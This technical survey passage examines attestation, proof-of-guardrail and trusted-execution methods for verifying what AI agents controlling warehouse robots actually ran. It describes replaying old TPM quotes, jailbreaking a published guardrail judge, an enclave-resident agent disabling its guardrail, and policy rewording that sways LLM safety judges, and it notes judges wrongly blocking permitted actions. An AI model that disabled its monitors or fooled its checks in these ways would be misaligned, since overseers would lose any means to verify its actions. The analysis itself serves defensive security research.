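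The gap concerns q. When a client opens a session, Veraison sends it a nonce, and the TPM signs that nonce as part of the quote. The checking procedure, tpm-enacttrust, verifies the signature and the register values but never compares the signed nonce with the one Veraison sent. Veraison copies the nonce from its own session into the final result, which gives the false impression that it has checked the signed one.

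An old quote could therefore pass for proof of the machine's present state. Suppose an intruder copies a good quote from the warehouse computer on Monday and replaces the navigator on Tuesday. The intruder can then answer a new challenge with Monday's quote. Its signature is still valid and its register values still match, so Veraison would report the machine as approved. The attack would keep working until someone changed the key or the expected values on the verifier.

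The evidence for the gap comes from the code, since Sokolov's August draft states that the run on the unmodified procedure did not include a replayed quote. The procedure never reads the nonce, so it would almost certainly accept a replayed quote. The original construction put the hash of the outcome in the same unread field, so Veraison would have failed to detect a forged outcome as well as an old nonce, unless another program checked them.

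Sokolov also read the code of four other procedures. One, parsec-tpm, has the same gap. The other three, which handle Arm platforms and AMD SEV-SNP, compare the nonce.

To fix this, a one-line change makes the signed nonce available to Veraison's policy rules, and a short rule compares it with the session's nonce. With both in place, Sokolov submitted the same quote twice. Veraison returned "affirming" in the session the quote was made for and "contraindicated" in a new one.

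Sokolov reported the gap to the Veraison project on 28 June. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that exposes the nonce and adds tests for replayed quotes, and a maintainer approved it. The proposal does not include the rule that makes the comparison, and Sokolov does not report that the project has merged it. Anyone using either TPM procedure should treat the gap as open and test their installation with an old quote. Both are reference procedures, and Sokolov does not claim to have found the fault in a live commercial service.

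A verifier that checks the nonce can still fail if an attacker knows it in advance. Keylime, an open-source system that regularly requests TPM quotes from a group of machines, had this flaw. OSV's *GHSA-q8w6-w55c-ccv5* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, reports that versions 7.14.0 and 7.14.1 always used the same nonce in one of their two modes. A developer had disabled the code that generated a random nonce and inserted a constant.

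An attacker with full administrator access could prepare 50 to 200 valid quotes, compromise the machine, and then send the quotes one at a time. Keylime would accept each one once. At one quote every ten seconds, this would hide the compromise for about 8 to 33 minutes, long enough for a robot to finish several errands. Keylime 7.14.2 restored the random nonce.

### A quote for every command, or one attested key

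The Keylime flaw also gives a rough idea of how fast a TPM can produce quotes. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6420* estimates that an attacker could collect those 50 to 200 quotes in about ten seconds, or roughly 50 to 200 milliseconds per quote.

Many robot controllers repeat their calculations hundreds of times a second. At 500 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 2 milliseconds, so one quote takes 25 to 100 cycles. The table shows what this would mean for the thirty-second drive to aisle 7.

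| What gets its own quote | Time between events | Quotes in 30 seconds | TPM time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tool call | One call in the whole drive | 1 | 0.05–0.2 seconds |
| Each velocity command | 50 milliseconds | 600 | 30–120 seconds |
| Each control cycle | 2 milliseconds | 15,000 | 12.5–50 minutes |

A quote for each tool call is feasible because it would add a fraction of a second to the language model's response time of 1 to 3 seconds. A quote for each velocity command would keep even the fastest TPM in this range busy for the entire drive, and a quote for each control cycle is not feasible. The estimate comes from a security advisory rather than a benchmark, does not name a chip, and leaves out the time needed to fetch a nonce over the network. But a TPM would have to be at least 25 times faster than the best case here to keep up with the control loop.

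The cheaper method is to attest a signing key once. The program that issues commands creates a key pair, and the hash of its public key takes the place of the outcome in the qualifying data:

q = H(public key) ‖ n

The verifier checks this quote and tells the controller to accept the key, for example by issuing a certificate. From then on, the program signs its commands with the private key, without using the TPM. Each signed message should contain a counter so the controller can reject an old command if someone sends it again.

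IETF groups are drafting standards for parts of this arrangement. *PKIX Evidence for Remote Attestation* (Ounsworth, Fiset and colleagues, 2025) defines a common format for a security module to report on itself and the keys it holds. *Nonce-based Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Signing Requests (CSRs)* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) covers how to prove that such evidence is fresh when a device requests a certificate. Neither draft is specific to robots.

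For fast commands, the signing key can't stay in the TPM, because the chip is too slow to sign each one. A robot's main processor can usually compute an elliptic-curve signature, a common modern type, in well under a millisecond, which would fit into a 2-millisecond cycle. That figure is a rule of thumb, and small processors can be much slower, so an engineer would have to time both signing and checking on the actual robot. Clock synchronisation raises a similar problem, and *PTP-Hardware‑Rooted-Attestation* (2025) proposes signing every timing message and moving the work to network cards or dedicated security modules where speed requires it.

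Moving the key out of the TPM makes it easier to steal, because an administrator can copy a key held in ordinary memory. A TEE lets the program sign quickly while the hardware keeps the key away from the host, but many robots' onboard computers lack a TEE that supports remote attestation.

### When the software changes after attestation

An attested key gives evidence about the machine's state only at the time of attestation. If the verifier approves the navigator's key at 8 a.m. and someone installs an altered navigator at noon that can still use the key, every command from the altered program will have a valid signature. The investigator will see an attested key and a complete series of signed commands, with no sign of the change.

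A quote for every action could reveal the change from the first command onwards, but only if the machine measured the altered program when it loaded, which Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can do for files. An attack on the running navigator leaves the registers unchanged, so neither per-action quotes nor signatures from the attested key would reveal it.

The designer can tie the key more closely to the approved program by having the program create the key inside a TEE and never store it elsewhere. The key then disappears when the program stops, and a replacement program has to create a new key and pass attestation again. This protects against an altered program that starts later, but not against an attacker who takes over the running one.

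An intruder with ten minutes' access to the navigator could also sign the next day's commands in advance, with the right counter values. Thomson (2025) warns of the same problem in a proposed web standard that uses TPMs, where someone with temporary access can generate signatures for later use unless the signed data includes fresh input from the server. The controller can prevent this by sending a new nonce at the start of each errand and requiring it in every command.

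Repeating the attestation shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed. With a new quote every ten seconds, the drive to aisle 7 needs about three quotes, each covering 5,000 control cycles. The TPM can prepare them in the background while the main processor signs commands. The controller also needs a time limit for accepting each result, which Sokolov treats separately from the nonce check.

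A new quote may only repeat old measurements. A bootloader's measurement, for example, normally changes only when someone updates the bootloader, according to the IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026). But an investigator can compare quotes from before and after a collision. If the registers match and the restart count in the quotes has not changed, the machine measured no new software in between, because programs can add to most TPM registers but cannot set them back without a restart.

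The periodic quotes can cover the commands as well. The program can keep a hash chain of its commands and put the latest value, h(k), into the qualifying data:

q = h(k) ‖ n

One quote then commits the operator to every command up to number k, in order, without a separate TPM signature for each. Sokolov describes a related method for records that go into a TPM register. Each record changes the register's expected value, so the verifier starts from the approved value, repeats each update from the log and compares the final result with the quote.

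Commands sent since the last quote have only their ordinary signatures. If a collision destroys the robot's computer nine seconds after a quote, the evidence for the drive is weakest in those nine seconds.

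## Proof-of-guardrail: showing that a safety check ran

A warehouse operator may promise that its robot's AI agent runs with a guardrail, a program such as ROSClaw's validator that checks an agent's inputs or proposed actions and can block them. The operator's customers and insurers can't tell whether the guardrail was on during a particular errand. The operator could publish the whole agent, but the agent's instructions and tools may be what the operator sells.

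In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to keep an agent private while proving that a public guardrail ran. They built it for OpenClaw, the agent program that ROSClaw is built on, and tested it on chat replies, without a robot.

### What goes into the enclave and what comes out

The method needs a TEE and a wrapper program, f, which contains the guardrail, g, and its settings.

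1. The developer publishes the source code of f.
2. The TEE loads f and records its measurement, m.
3. The developer loads the private agent, A, into the running wrapper. Because A arrives after the measurement, it does not affect m.
4. A user sends an input, x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail to its tool calls and output, and produces a response, r.
5. The wrapper hashes the input and response, and the TEE signs the hash together with m.
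6. The user receives the response and the signed attestation document, σ.

In symbols, the last steps are

d = H(x, r)

σ = Sign(m, d)

This is Sokolov's output binding with the user's input added to the hash. The source code of f must be public so that anyone can confirm that f releases a response only after g has checked it. The measurement shows that this f ran in the TEE, and d ties it to one response. The developer can keep the agent's instructions secret and rewrite them without changing m.

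In the OpenClaw version, f is a complete system image with a small Linux kernel. At startup, it launches a local server that relays requests to a language model. OpenClaw has no other route to a model, so the server can apply the guardrail to every input, tool call and output. The team turned off streaming, the word-by-word display of replies, to make the guardrail easier to run.

The TEE was AWS Nitro Enclaves, which isolates a virtual machine on an Amazon cloud server. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, the Nitro Hypervisor generates the attestation document, so the user has to trust Amazon. Jin and colleagues accept this because the developer already relies on the cloud provider. The arrangement would be poor if Amazon also operated the robot, because the operator would then be attesting to its own system.

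### Checking a proof offline

The user needs the response, the attestation document and Amazon's public root certificate, and does not have to contact the developer again. Sahara AI's project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, gives the steps. The user checks the signature and the measurement as usual, then hashes the response text and compares the result with the hash in the document.

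The user can get the expected measurement from an image that the developer released or, more safely, by rebuilding the image from the source code. As Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, attestation proves the identity of code, not that the code is benign. A hash is reassuring only if someone has audited the source and can reproduce the same hash from it.

The instructions tell users to compare a register called PCR2, which covers the application. AWS's documentation shows that PCR2 leaves out the kernel and start-up files, which PCR1 covers. An altered kernel could interfere with the guardrail, so a careful user would also compare PCR1 and PCR0, which covers the image file.

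The team's demonstration on Telegram, a messaging service, is less strict than the protocol. It produces a proof only when the user asks or the agent decides to offer one, and it leaves the input out of the hash. A dishonest developer could obtain a proof for a reply to one question, then present that reply and its proof as the answer to another. On a robot, the proof for "proceed" might come from a request made when the aisle was empty.

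The language model also writes an attested reply twice, once for the attestation server and once for the user, and the versions can differ. In the paper's example conversation, the message on the screen begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", while the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". Those two mean the same thing, but a robot might receive a speed of 0.8 metres per second while the proof covers 0.5. The published steps would not catch this, because the user hashes the copy of the text that comes with the document. To catch it, the user also has to compare that copy with the message itself. A robot system would need to hash the exact bytes it sends to the controller.

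### Three forgeries and the cost of the enclave

Jin and colleagues simulated three ways to pass off a false proof, and verification failed in every trial. Changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials) produced a wrong measurement, changing a random byte of the attestation document (100 trials) made the signature invalid, and changing the response (100 trials) produced a wrong hash.

These results show that the team implemented the checks correctly. They are weak evidence that the system would withstand a determined attacker, because each forgery changed something the verifier compares directly. The team did not report trying to break the TEE or take over the wrapper from inside.

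For the timing tests, OpenClaw used GPT-5.1 with two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, checked conversations from the ToxicChat data set. Loki, a fact-checking program, extracted claims from the agent's answers to factual questions and searched the web for evidence.

| Task | Ordinary server | Nitro enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
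| Reply to a ToxicChat prompt | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Reply to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Producing the attestation document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The paper gives an average overhead of 34% and attributes the slowdown in the table to encryption and network proxies. The percentages are rough because the model calls went to outside services, whose response times varied widely.

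Each proof takes 98 milliseconds, so producing one for every velocity command would be as impractical as using TPM quotes. Other hardware is faster. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that lets regulators observe AI agents inside a TEE. On an Intel TDX server, the system took about 4 milliseconds to produce a hardware attestation and about 0.1 milliseconds to sign with an attested key.

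The enclave also needs a larger server, since the whole guardrail system has to fit in memory. Jin and colleagues paid $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw. The larger server still costs only about $140 a month, which is little compared with the price of a warehouse robot.

### A check that ran can still be wrong

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. An unsafe reply that the guardrail misses still gets a valid proof. In their measurements, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the non-factual answers.

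Errors like these are accidental. A malicious developer can do more harm by jailbreaking the guardrail, which means finding wording that makes it approve something it should block. The method requires the guardrail to be public, so the developer can run a private copy and try thousands of phrasings before using one. The developer can then use the agent's secret instructions to make it write in that style. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers and still presents a genuine proof.

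Sahara AI argues in *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe*, a post for general readers, that the proof stops developers from skipping or swapping the guardrail, and that jailbreaking is a much narrower problem that researchers can work on in the open. Stopping a silent swap is useful, because an investigator would otherwise have only the developer's word. But calling jailbreaking "much narrower" understates the problem when a guardrail misses 46% of unsafe examples. Jin and colleagues suggest that users should demand proofs for guardrails that the research community has tested and regards as best practice. Users would then at least know the guardrail's error rate.

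In the experiments, the measurement also covered the wrapper that called Llama Guard but not the model itself, because the model's weights were outside the enclave. The wrapper sent each text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an outside service that passes requests to model providers. Xie and colleagues explain that a router like this decrypts each request before forwarding it, and that the agent can't verify that the router returned the provider's exact reply. A compromised router could return "safe" every time without changing m. Certificate pinning, which Jin and colleagues suggest, confirms that the wrapper reached the right service, but the user still has to trust that service.

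Xie and colleagues solve this by also putting the part of the router that handles the text in an enclave. Their version has 851 lines of code on this trusted path and adds about 6 milliseconds per request. It still depends on the model provider being honest. Running the guardrail model inside a TEE would remove that dependence for the guardrail, but would require much larger hardware.

### What the private agent can do from inside

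Because the agent is private, nobody outside can inspect it, and it runs in the same enclave as the guardrail. OpenClaw agents can execute tools, some of which run code. If the agent could run any command, it might disable the guardrail after the TEE had measured it, or send its own text to the attestation server, which accepts data from inside the enclave and returns a signed document. In either case, m would stay the same.

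Jin and colleagues recommend limiting the private part of the agent to prompts and other material that can't execute. The private part then consists of instructions to a language model, and all the code is public and measured. In *ClawGuard*, a post about the prototype, Jin says its assurance assumes that no arbitrary commands can run inside the enclave, and lists stronger execution limits as future work. A valid signature doesn't establish that assumption, so users of the current prototype have to check it in the code.

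### Speed and zone limits for the warehouse robot

Nobody appears to have tested proof-of-guardrail on a robot, but the design would apply to the warehouse errand in the following way. The public wrapper would hold the speed limit and a map of the permitted zones. The operator's prompt and its methods for choosing tasks would be the private agent. The model would propose a destination, p, and a maximum speed, s, and the wrapper would release the tool call only if

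0 < s ≤ 1.0 and p ∈ Z

where Z is the permitted area. If Z contained aisle 7, "drive to aisle 7, no faster than 1 metre per second" would pass. A request for 1.5 metres per second would fail, however persuasively the model explained the urgency. The attestation would cover the worker's request, the robot's reported position, the exact tool call and a nonce, so that nobody could reuse the proof for a later errand.

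The limits have to be part of the measured program. If the operator loaded them afterwards with the private agent, the operator could set the maximum to 5 metres per second and still obtain a matching measurement. The zone map is harder because it changes when aisles close for cleaning or repairs. The operator could build and publish a new image for each change, or have the warehouse's safety manager sign each map and include the map's hash in the attestation.

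An investigator with such a proof would know that the wrapper had applied a 1 metre per second limit to this tool call. The proof would not cover commands that bypassed the wrapper. It also would not show that the robot stayed in the permitted area, because the navigator's route between two permitted points can cross a forbidden zone.

### Why a number is easier to inspect than a judge

A reviewer can read the speed rule in a minute and test its edges with 0.99, 1.0 and 1.01. Those tests can miss mistakes, such as writing "block if s > 1.0" instead of "allow if s ≤ 1.0". The two versions give the same result for ordinary numbers but not for NaN ("not a number"), a special value that software can produce, for example by dividing zero by zero. Any comparison of size with NaN is false, so the first version would let it through and the second would stop it. A reviewer can find this fault by reading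 one line, and the measurement then shows whether the corrected line was in the program that ran.

Publishing the rule also does little to help a dishonest developer evade it, because knowing that the limit is 1.0 doesn't help anyone get a value of 1.5 past the check. Publishing a language-model judge would be riskier, because a developer could use a copy to search for wording that fools it.

A language-model judge checks whether a proposed action complies with a policy. Its hash can prove which weights ran, but nobody can work out from billions of weights which commands the judge will approve. A reviewer has to estimate the error rate from examples, and that estimate may not hold for other cases.

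KNOX combines exact rules with a judge. The rules compare each tool call with a plan made beforehand, check system calls against a permitted list, and stop the agent at set limits. Duddu and colleagues report that, in tests with simulated office and shopping tools, the rules made no errors on the actions visible to them. The judge decided whether disclosures of personal data complied with privacy law. It blocked every forbidden disclosure with two of the three agent models tested, but only 81.8% with the third. It also wrongly blocked 4% to 10% of permitted disclosures. The rules' perfect score is partly true by definition, because the plan determined which tool calls were correct. The rules would therefore also enforce a mistake in the plan, such as sending a robot down the wrong aisle.

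The wording of a policy can also change a judge's verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges the same records of agent behaviour with differently worded versions of the same policy. Three human annotators certified that the versions meant the same thing. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation from repeating an identical prompt. Moving an exception from the middle of a rule to a separate section at the start had the largest effect on three of the four main models. A developer could therefore try several honest-looking versions of a safety policy and publish the one most favourable to its own agent. With a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than repeating the prompt did, so better models may reduce the problem.

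General-purpose judges may also check for the wrong thing. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard moderates content and does not specifically analyze actions. Its verdict on a command that deletes every file depends on the surrounding text rather than on the deletion being irreversible. Llama Guard might well pass "Drive forward at 1.5 metres per second" because the command contains nothing offensive.

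Still, a judge can catch things that a speed limit can't. If a worker types "get the pallet even if you have to push people aside", the resulting tool call may have a permitted destination and speed, but a judge that reads the request might refuse it. An operator could use both checks and record their verdicts separately, as KNOX does, so that an investigator can tell which approval came from a fixed rule and which came from a model.

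### What happens after approval

Both kinds of check examine a proposed command, but the tool that receives it may do something else. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) gives a mathematical proof of safety for a fixed-rule guardrail, but the proof assumes that execution matches the structured command the guardrail checked. On the warehouse robot, a faulty drive function could ignore the speed cap. Duddu and colleagues measured a software version of this problem with 100 simulated deviations, some of them inside a tool where their monitor could not detect them. The monitor alone prevented 74%, and adding operating-system restrictions prevented the rest. The hardware quote did not directly show that those restrictions were in place, and the team leaves proving this for future work.

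Fixed limits also ignore the robot's surroundings, which is why ROSClaw offers a separate obstacle check. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) proposes checking each action against the real state of the system before carrying it out. For a robot, a simple version would limit the speed according to the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the robot brakes at a metres per second squared and the obstacle is D metres away, then, ignoring reaction time, it can stop in time only if

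v ≤ √(2aD)

With a = 0.5 and a person half a metre ahead, the limit is about 0.71 metres per second. The robot's usual speed of 0.8 would fail this test, though it is well under the fixed limit of 1.0. The formula is as easy to inspect as the fixed limit, but it needs an accurate, recent distance measurement. A wrapper in a data centre would receive that distance late and only once per tool call, so this check has to run on the robot.

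## Attested cloud inference for home robots, and enclaves on the robot itself

OpenMind makes operating software for robots, including home robots. In December 2025, NEAR AI (2025) announced that OpenMind was using NEAR AI's cloud service, which runs AI models inside TEEs in a data centre. The main purpose is privacy, because a home robot maps the rooms and may overhear the family. A service that can prove where a model ran could also help an investigator determine which software chose a robot's command.

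### What the cloud service proves

According to NEAR AI, the robot encrypts its data before sending it to the cloud. A confidential virtual machine, protected by Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential-computing hardware, decrypts the data, runs the model and encrypts the result. The robot decrypts the result, and the user receives a cryptographic proof they can check. NEAR AI claims that nobody, including its own staff, can access the raw data during processing. It also expects robots to become cheaper, since they can use large models without carrying a powerful GPU.

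At first, NEAR AI was the main verifier of its own quotes, although it published the raw evidence so that others could check them. In August 2026, it added Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service (NEAR AI, 2026). Intel checks the quote's signature, compares the trusted computing base (everything the isolation depends on) with its own reference values, and returns a signed token. Customers no longer have to rely on NEAR AI's verification, but they still have to trust Intel, which both makes the processor and verifies it.

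The token shows that the work ran in a genuine TDX virtual machine whose trusted base matches Intel's reference values. NEAR AI's conclusion that the operator can't read the data holds only if the software inside the virtual machine doesn't send the data out. Intel's reference values cover only its own platform, so somebody has to audit the application itself, as with proof-of-guardrail.

NEAR AI does not describe Intel checking the GPU's own report, although the GPU does most of the model's computation. It also does not state whether the signed evidence includes a hash of the model's reply, which output binding requires.

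The two announcements include no delay measurements or security tests of the combined system, and no outside group appears to have tested it. NEAR AI's founder, Illia Polosukhin, is a personal investor in OpenMind, so the companies' praise for each other is not independent.

### The half of the errand that stays unattested

If the warehouse robot used this service for its errand to aisle 7, the evidence would cover one step of five.

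| Step | Evidence from the cloud service |
|---|---|
| The camera program captures a view of the aisle | None |
| The robot encrypts the image and sends the request | None |
| The model proposes "drive to aisle 7, no faster than 1 metre per second" | A quote for the virtual machine and Intel's token |
| The robot decrypts the reply and passes it to the navigator | None |
| The controller turns the wheels | None |

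An intruder who had altered the program that receives the reply could change the limit to 1.5 metres per second before it reached the navigator. The robot would then drive too fast even though the quote, the token and the model's reply were all genuine.

The privacy claim has the same gap. The robot holds the images unencrypted before it sends them, so malicious software on the robot could send a second copy elsewhere. The robot's software also has to check the attestation before it releases any data, or it might encrypt the data for an impostor's server. NEAR AI's announcements do not cover attestation of the robot's own software.

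### Early attempts to protect ROS

Well before this, Staffa, Mazzeo and Sgaglione (2018), in *Hardening ROS via Hardware-assisted Trusted Execution Environment*, proposed secure enclaves for humanoid robots that run ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2. They worried that an attacker could make a robot injure someone nearby. They said that nobody had yet investigated enclaves as a solution in this field, and urged developers to plan for them when designing a robot.

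Five years later, *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) combined trusted hardware with a runtime monitor, a program that checks events against written rules as they happen. The monitor runs outside the TEE to keep the protected code small. This leaves the monitor exposed, so the team also planned for an attacker who takes over the whole computer.

Their defence is a log that relies on a hardware security module (HSM), a separate device that stores keys and computes with them. The HSM generates a long random key in advance, and someone keeps a copy in a safe place. For each log entry D, the HSM takes the next unused piece of the key, C, and computes

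m = HMAC( C, file ‖ position ‖ length ‖ key position ‖ D )

HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key, so only someone who has C can compute m. The HSM then overwrites C with random data.

Suppose an intruder takes over the warehouse robot at noon and wants to hide a collision from 11 a.m. The robot no longer has the keys it used that morning, so the intruder can't compute valid codes for altered entries. An ordinary hash chain wouldn't prevent the change, because the intruder could recompute it. The intruder can still invent entries after noon. Whoever holds the safe copy of the key could forge the entire log, so that person should not work for the operator.

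Abela and colleagues had connected their monitor to a ROS system, where it received messages and could send commands back, but they were still building the protected set-up for the robot version. Their timing figures come from a chat program on a cloud server. Monitoring the program inside an isolated container added about 0.02% to its running time. The test included pauses to imitate a person using the program, so the computer spent much of the running time waiting. The relative overhead would probably be larger for a robot's control loop.

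Some later work moved to the layers below ROS. For example, Wagner, Birnstill and Beyerer added TPM attestation to DDS. Researchers on embedded systems, the small computers inside machines, have also tried to prove what a controller did, not just what software it loaded.

### What the robot's main computer can protect

NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a current computer module for robots, combines Arm processor cores with a Blackwell GPU. Arm's TrustZone can keep a signing key or a small program out of reach of Linux. But robots normally run their AI models on the GPU through a Linux driver. An intruder who controls Linux can therefore change the model's weights or output, and a key in TrustZone would then sign the altered tool call.

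NVIDIA sells confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs for servers, but a robot module may not have the feature even if its GPU belongs to the same generation. Anyone who needs an attested model on the robot should ask the manufacturer for an attestation quote that a remote party can verify, and ask whether it covers the GPU's firmware and the model's weights.

Speed is another obstacle. Felber and co-authors evaluated several kinds of TEE, from process enclaves to confidential virtual machines, for programs that have to meet deadlines, and note that the performance overhead still limits how much these programs can benefit.

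### APEX: proof that a routine ran

A measurement shows that a program was in memory, but not that it ran or finished. On the warehouse robot, this gap matters most in the microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips that might operate the wheels and brakes. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) presents a way for such a chip to prove that it ran a given routine and produced a given output. The design is called VAPE in this version and APEX in later papers.

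Suppose a verifier wants proof that the wheel controller ran its braking routine.

1. The verifier sends a random challenge, c, and the memory addresses of the routine and its output.
2. The chip starts the routine at its first instruction, and an added circuit sets a one-bit flag, EXEC, to 1.
3. The circuit resets EXEC to 0 if anything interrupts the routine, or changes its code or output before the proof is complete.
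4. A program in read-only memory computes the proof, p.
5. The verifier repeats the calculation with the code it expects, the reported output and EXEC = 1, then compares the results.

The proof is

p = HMAC( KDF(K, c), code ‖ output ‖ settings ‖ EXEC )

where K is a secret key in the chip and KDF is a function that derives a one-time key from K and the challenge. No software on the chip can write to EXEC. Malware could still prevent the robot from braking, but it could not then produce a valid proof that the braking routine had run.

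The team implemented the design on the MSP430, a simple microcontroller from Texas Instruments, using an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The extra hardware increased the number of registers by about 2% and the number of lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic units, by about 12%. The cheapest TPM cost about ten times as much as the microcontroller. The team verified the new circuits with software that examines every reachable state of a design. A robot maker can't install APEX on an existing chip, because the chip's manufacturer has to build in the extra hardware.

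The ban on interruptions can delay a robot's controller. If the controller repeats its calculations every 2 milliseconds, a protected routine that takes 5 milliseconds would make it miss at least one cycle. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues discuss ways to relax the rule. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) addresses proofs of execution for systems with deadlines.

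The proof is also weak evidence if the verifier belongs to the operator. The prover and the verifier hold the same key, as with SROS 2's encrypted messages, so the operator could fabricate a proof that the brakes had worked.

APEX can detect when other software on the chip fakes a report from a sensor or actuator. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues write that the method can produce sensors and actuators that "cannot lie", but it does not show that a report is accurate. For example, APEX can prove that the genuine routine read a wheel sensor and reported 0.8 metres per second, but not that the robot was moving at that speed. The routine itself may also have bugs. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) points out that APEX by default offers no protection if an attacker exploits such a bug to run the routine's instructions in the wrong order.

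### OAT and ARI: recording the path through the program

A program's control flow is the order in which it executes its instructions. A robot's program might check for obstacles, then calculate a speed, then release the brake. An attacker who exploits a bug can make the program jump straight to the brake release without changing the measured code.

*OAT* (2018) presents a system that attests the control flow of one operation at a time on small Arm devices that run without an operating system. The system also checks critical data, because an attacker could raise a stored speed limit from 1 to 5 metres per second without changing the control flow. In tests with real embedded programs, it added 2.7% to the running time.

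A robot that works alone for an hour needs more than this. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that receives a new destination. The drone stores the destination within a few function calls, but a malicious one might not cause damage until much later in the flight. ARI therefore covers the entire mission, including its timing.

Recording every control-flow event would slow the autopilot so much that the aircraft couldn't fly. ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones, produced over 3.1 million of these events per second in a test flight, and a simple adaptation of earlier methods added 522% to its running time. ARI divides the program into isolated compartments and records the full execution path only inside the critical ones. It also records critical variables and the time of each move between compartments. The isolation prevents a bug in an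 unrecorded part, such as video processing, from corrupting the flight controls unnoticed.

Wang and colleagues tested ARI on a drone autopilot, a rover, a syringe pump, a house alarm and an oxygen concentrator. The hardware included a Raspberry Pi 3 and a small NXP microcontroller board. The table gives the results for the one-hour drone mission. "By controller" and "by peripheral" are two ways of grouping the program's functions into compartments.

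| Compartments | Part recorded in full | Added running time | Log size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By controller | Fail-safe | 13.9% | 0.32 GB | 1.35 minutes |
| By controller | Attitude (tilt and heading) | 17.2% | 0.65 GB | 10.37 minutes |
| By peripheral | Fail-safe | 6.7% | 0.03 GB | 1.22 minutes |
| By peripheral | Attitude (tilt and heading) | 10.7% | 0.39 GB | 8.88 minutes |

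A log of every control-flow event would have taken 1.16 GB. On a real quadcopter, the slowest of the four settings added between 4% and 30% to the running time of each of 22 tasks, and none exceeded its time limit. But the team compared only each task's average time with the limit, so occasional runs could still have exceeded it. They did a stricter worst-case analysis for the syringe pump and the oxygen concentrator, and both passed.

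The value of the evidence depends on which parts are chosen as critical. In a study with 21 developers, 93.7% of the policies chosen on the first attempt detected the intended attack. Most of the wrong choices came from people with no experience of robotic vehicles, and all of them succeeded on the second try. But the developers knew which attack to look for, while an engineer setting up the warehouse robot would have to choose before knowing what might go wrong.

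For the warehouse robot, ARI could help show whether the navigator processed the tool call properly or an intruder diverted it partway through. It would reveal much less about the model's choice. A neural network performs nearly the same sequence of calculations whether it proposes a safe destination or a dangerous one, so its control flow contains little information about the decision. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that ARI can't confirm an attack on a sensor, although its records may contain inconsistencies that suggest one.

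Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARTO*, tested a newer system on autopilots for robotic vehicles. They report that it counters both control-flow and data-only attacks within real-time limits, and that operations run faster than under earlier methods. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) aims to protect the measuring code so that its evidence remains trustworthy even after an attacker has taken over the application around it.

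### RT-TEE: keeping the controls running

All these methods produce evidence, but none guarantees that the robot will brake. An ordinary TEE doesn't either, because a hostile operating system can refuse to give the protected program any processor time. *RT-TEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a TEE built on Arm TrustZone that guarantees critical tasks processor time and device access even if the operating system is hostile.

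*Demo*, a later summary by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), lists the hardware that RT-TEE needs: a chip that lets the TEE control access to every device, a protected timer that can take the processor back from untrusted software, and a clock that untrusted software can't change. A small trusted scheduler then divides the processor's time between the secure and normal worlds, so the normal world can keep its own complicated scheduler, which doesn't need to be trusted.

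Access to the motors and sensors needs similar protection. One monitor checks which device a program addresses and with what values, and another stops a program from occupying a device for too long. Device drivers are often large, so putting them all in the secure world would add a lot of code that must be trusted. RT-TEE instead records the messages a driver normally sends to a device and replays them when needed.

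In the demonstration, the attacker halved the processor's speed, without altering any code or message, while a simulated drone estimated its position from recorded flight data. With OP-TEE, a widely used TrustZone system, the drone strayed more than 3 metres from its path and crashed into machinery. RT-TEE rejected the speed change while critical tasks were running, and the error stayed small. On the warehouse robot, an obstacle check that normally takes 30 of its allotted 50 milliseconds could take 60 after such an attack and miss its deadline every time.

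Wang, Li and colleagues tested RT-TEE on simulated rovers and planes, and on a simulated and a real quadcopter. Their public code runs on an emulator, so another laboratory would have to adapt it before repeating the real flight. *Ringmaster* (2026) describes a more recent TrustZone system, tested on a drone's Raspberry Pi 4b. Its protected programs can use the ordinary operating system's services but keep running if that system stops providing them. This design reduces throughput by 0% to 3%.

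A robot maker could give the logging program the same guarantee, so that an intruder who controlled Linux could not stop it just before a collision.

An attestation result can also arrive too late. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) treats a TPM result as useful only if it is valid, recent and complete before a physical deadline. The study combined a simulated vehicle with measured delays from real attestation components. If the warehouse robot is 0.4 metres from a doorway and moving at 0.8 metres per second, it will enter in half a second. An attestation check that takes 0.6 seconds can't stop it in time, even if the result is correct. The study found that the interval between attestations matters about as much as the delay in reaching a decision. An operator can shorten this interval without changing the hardware.

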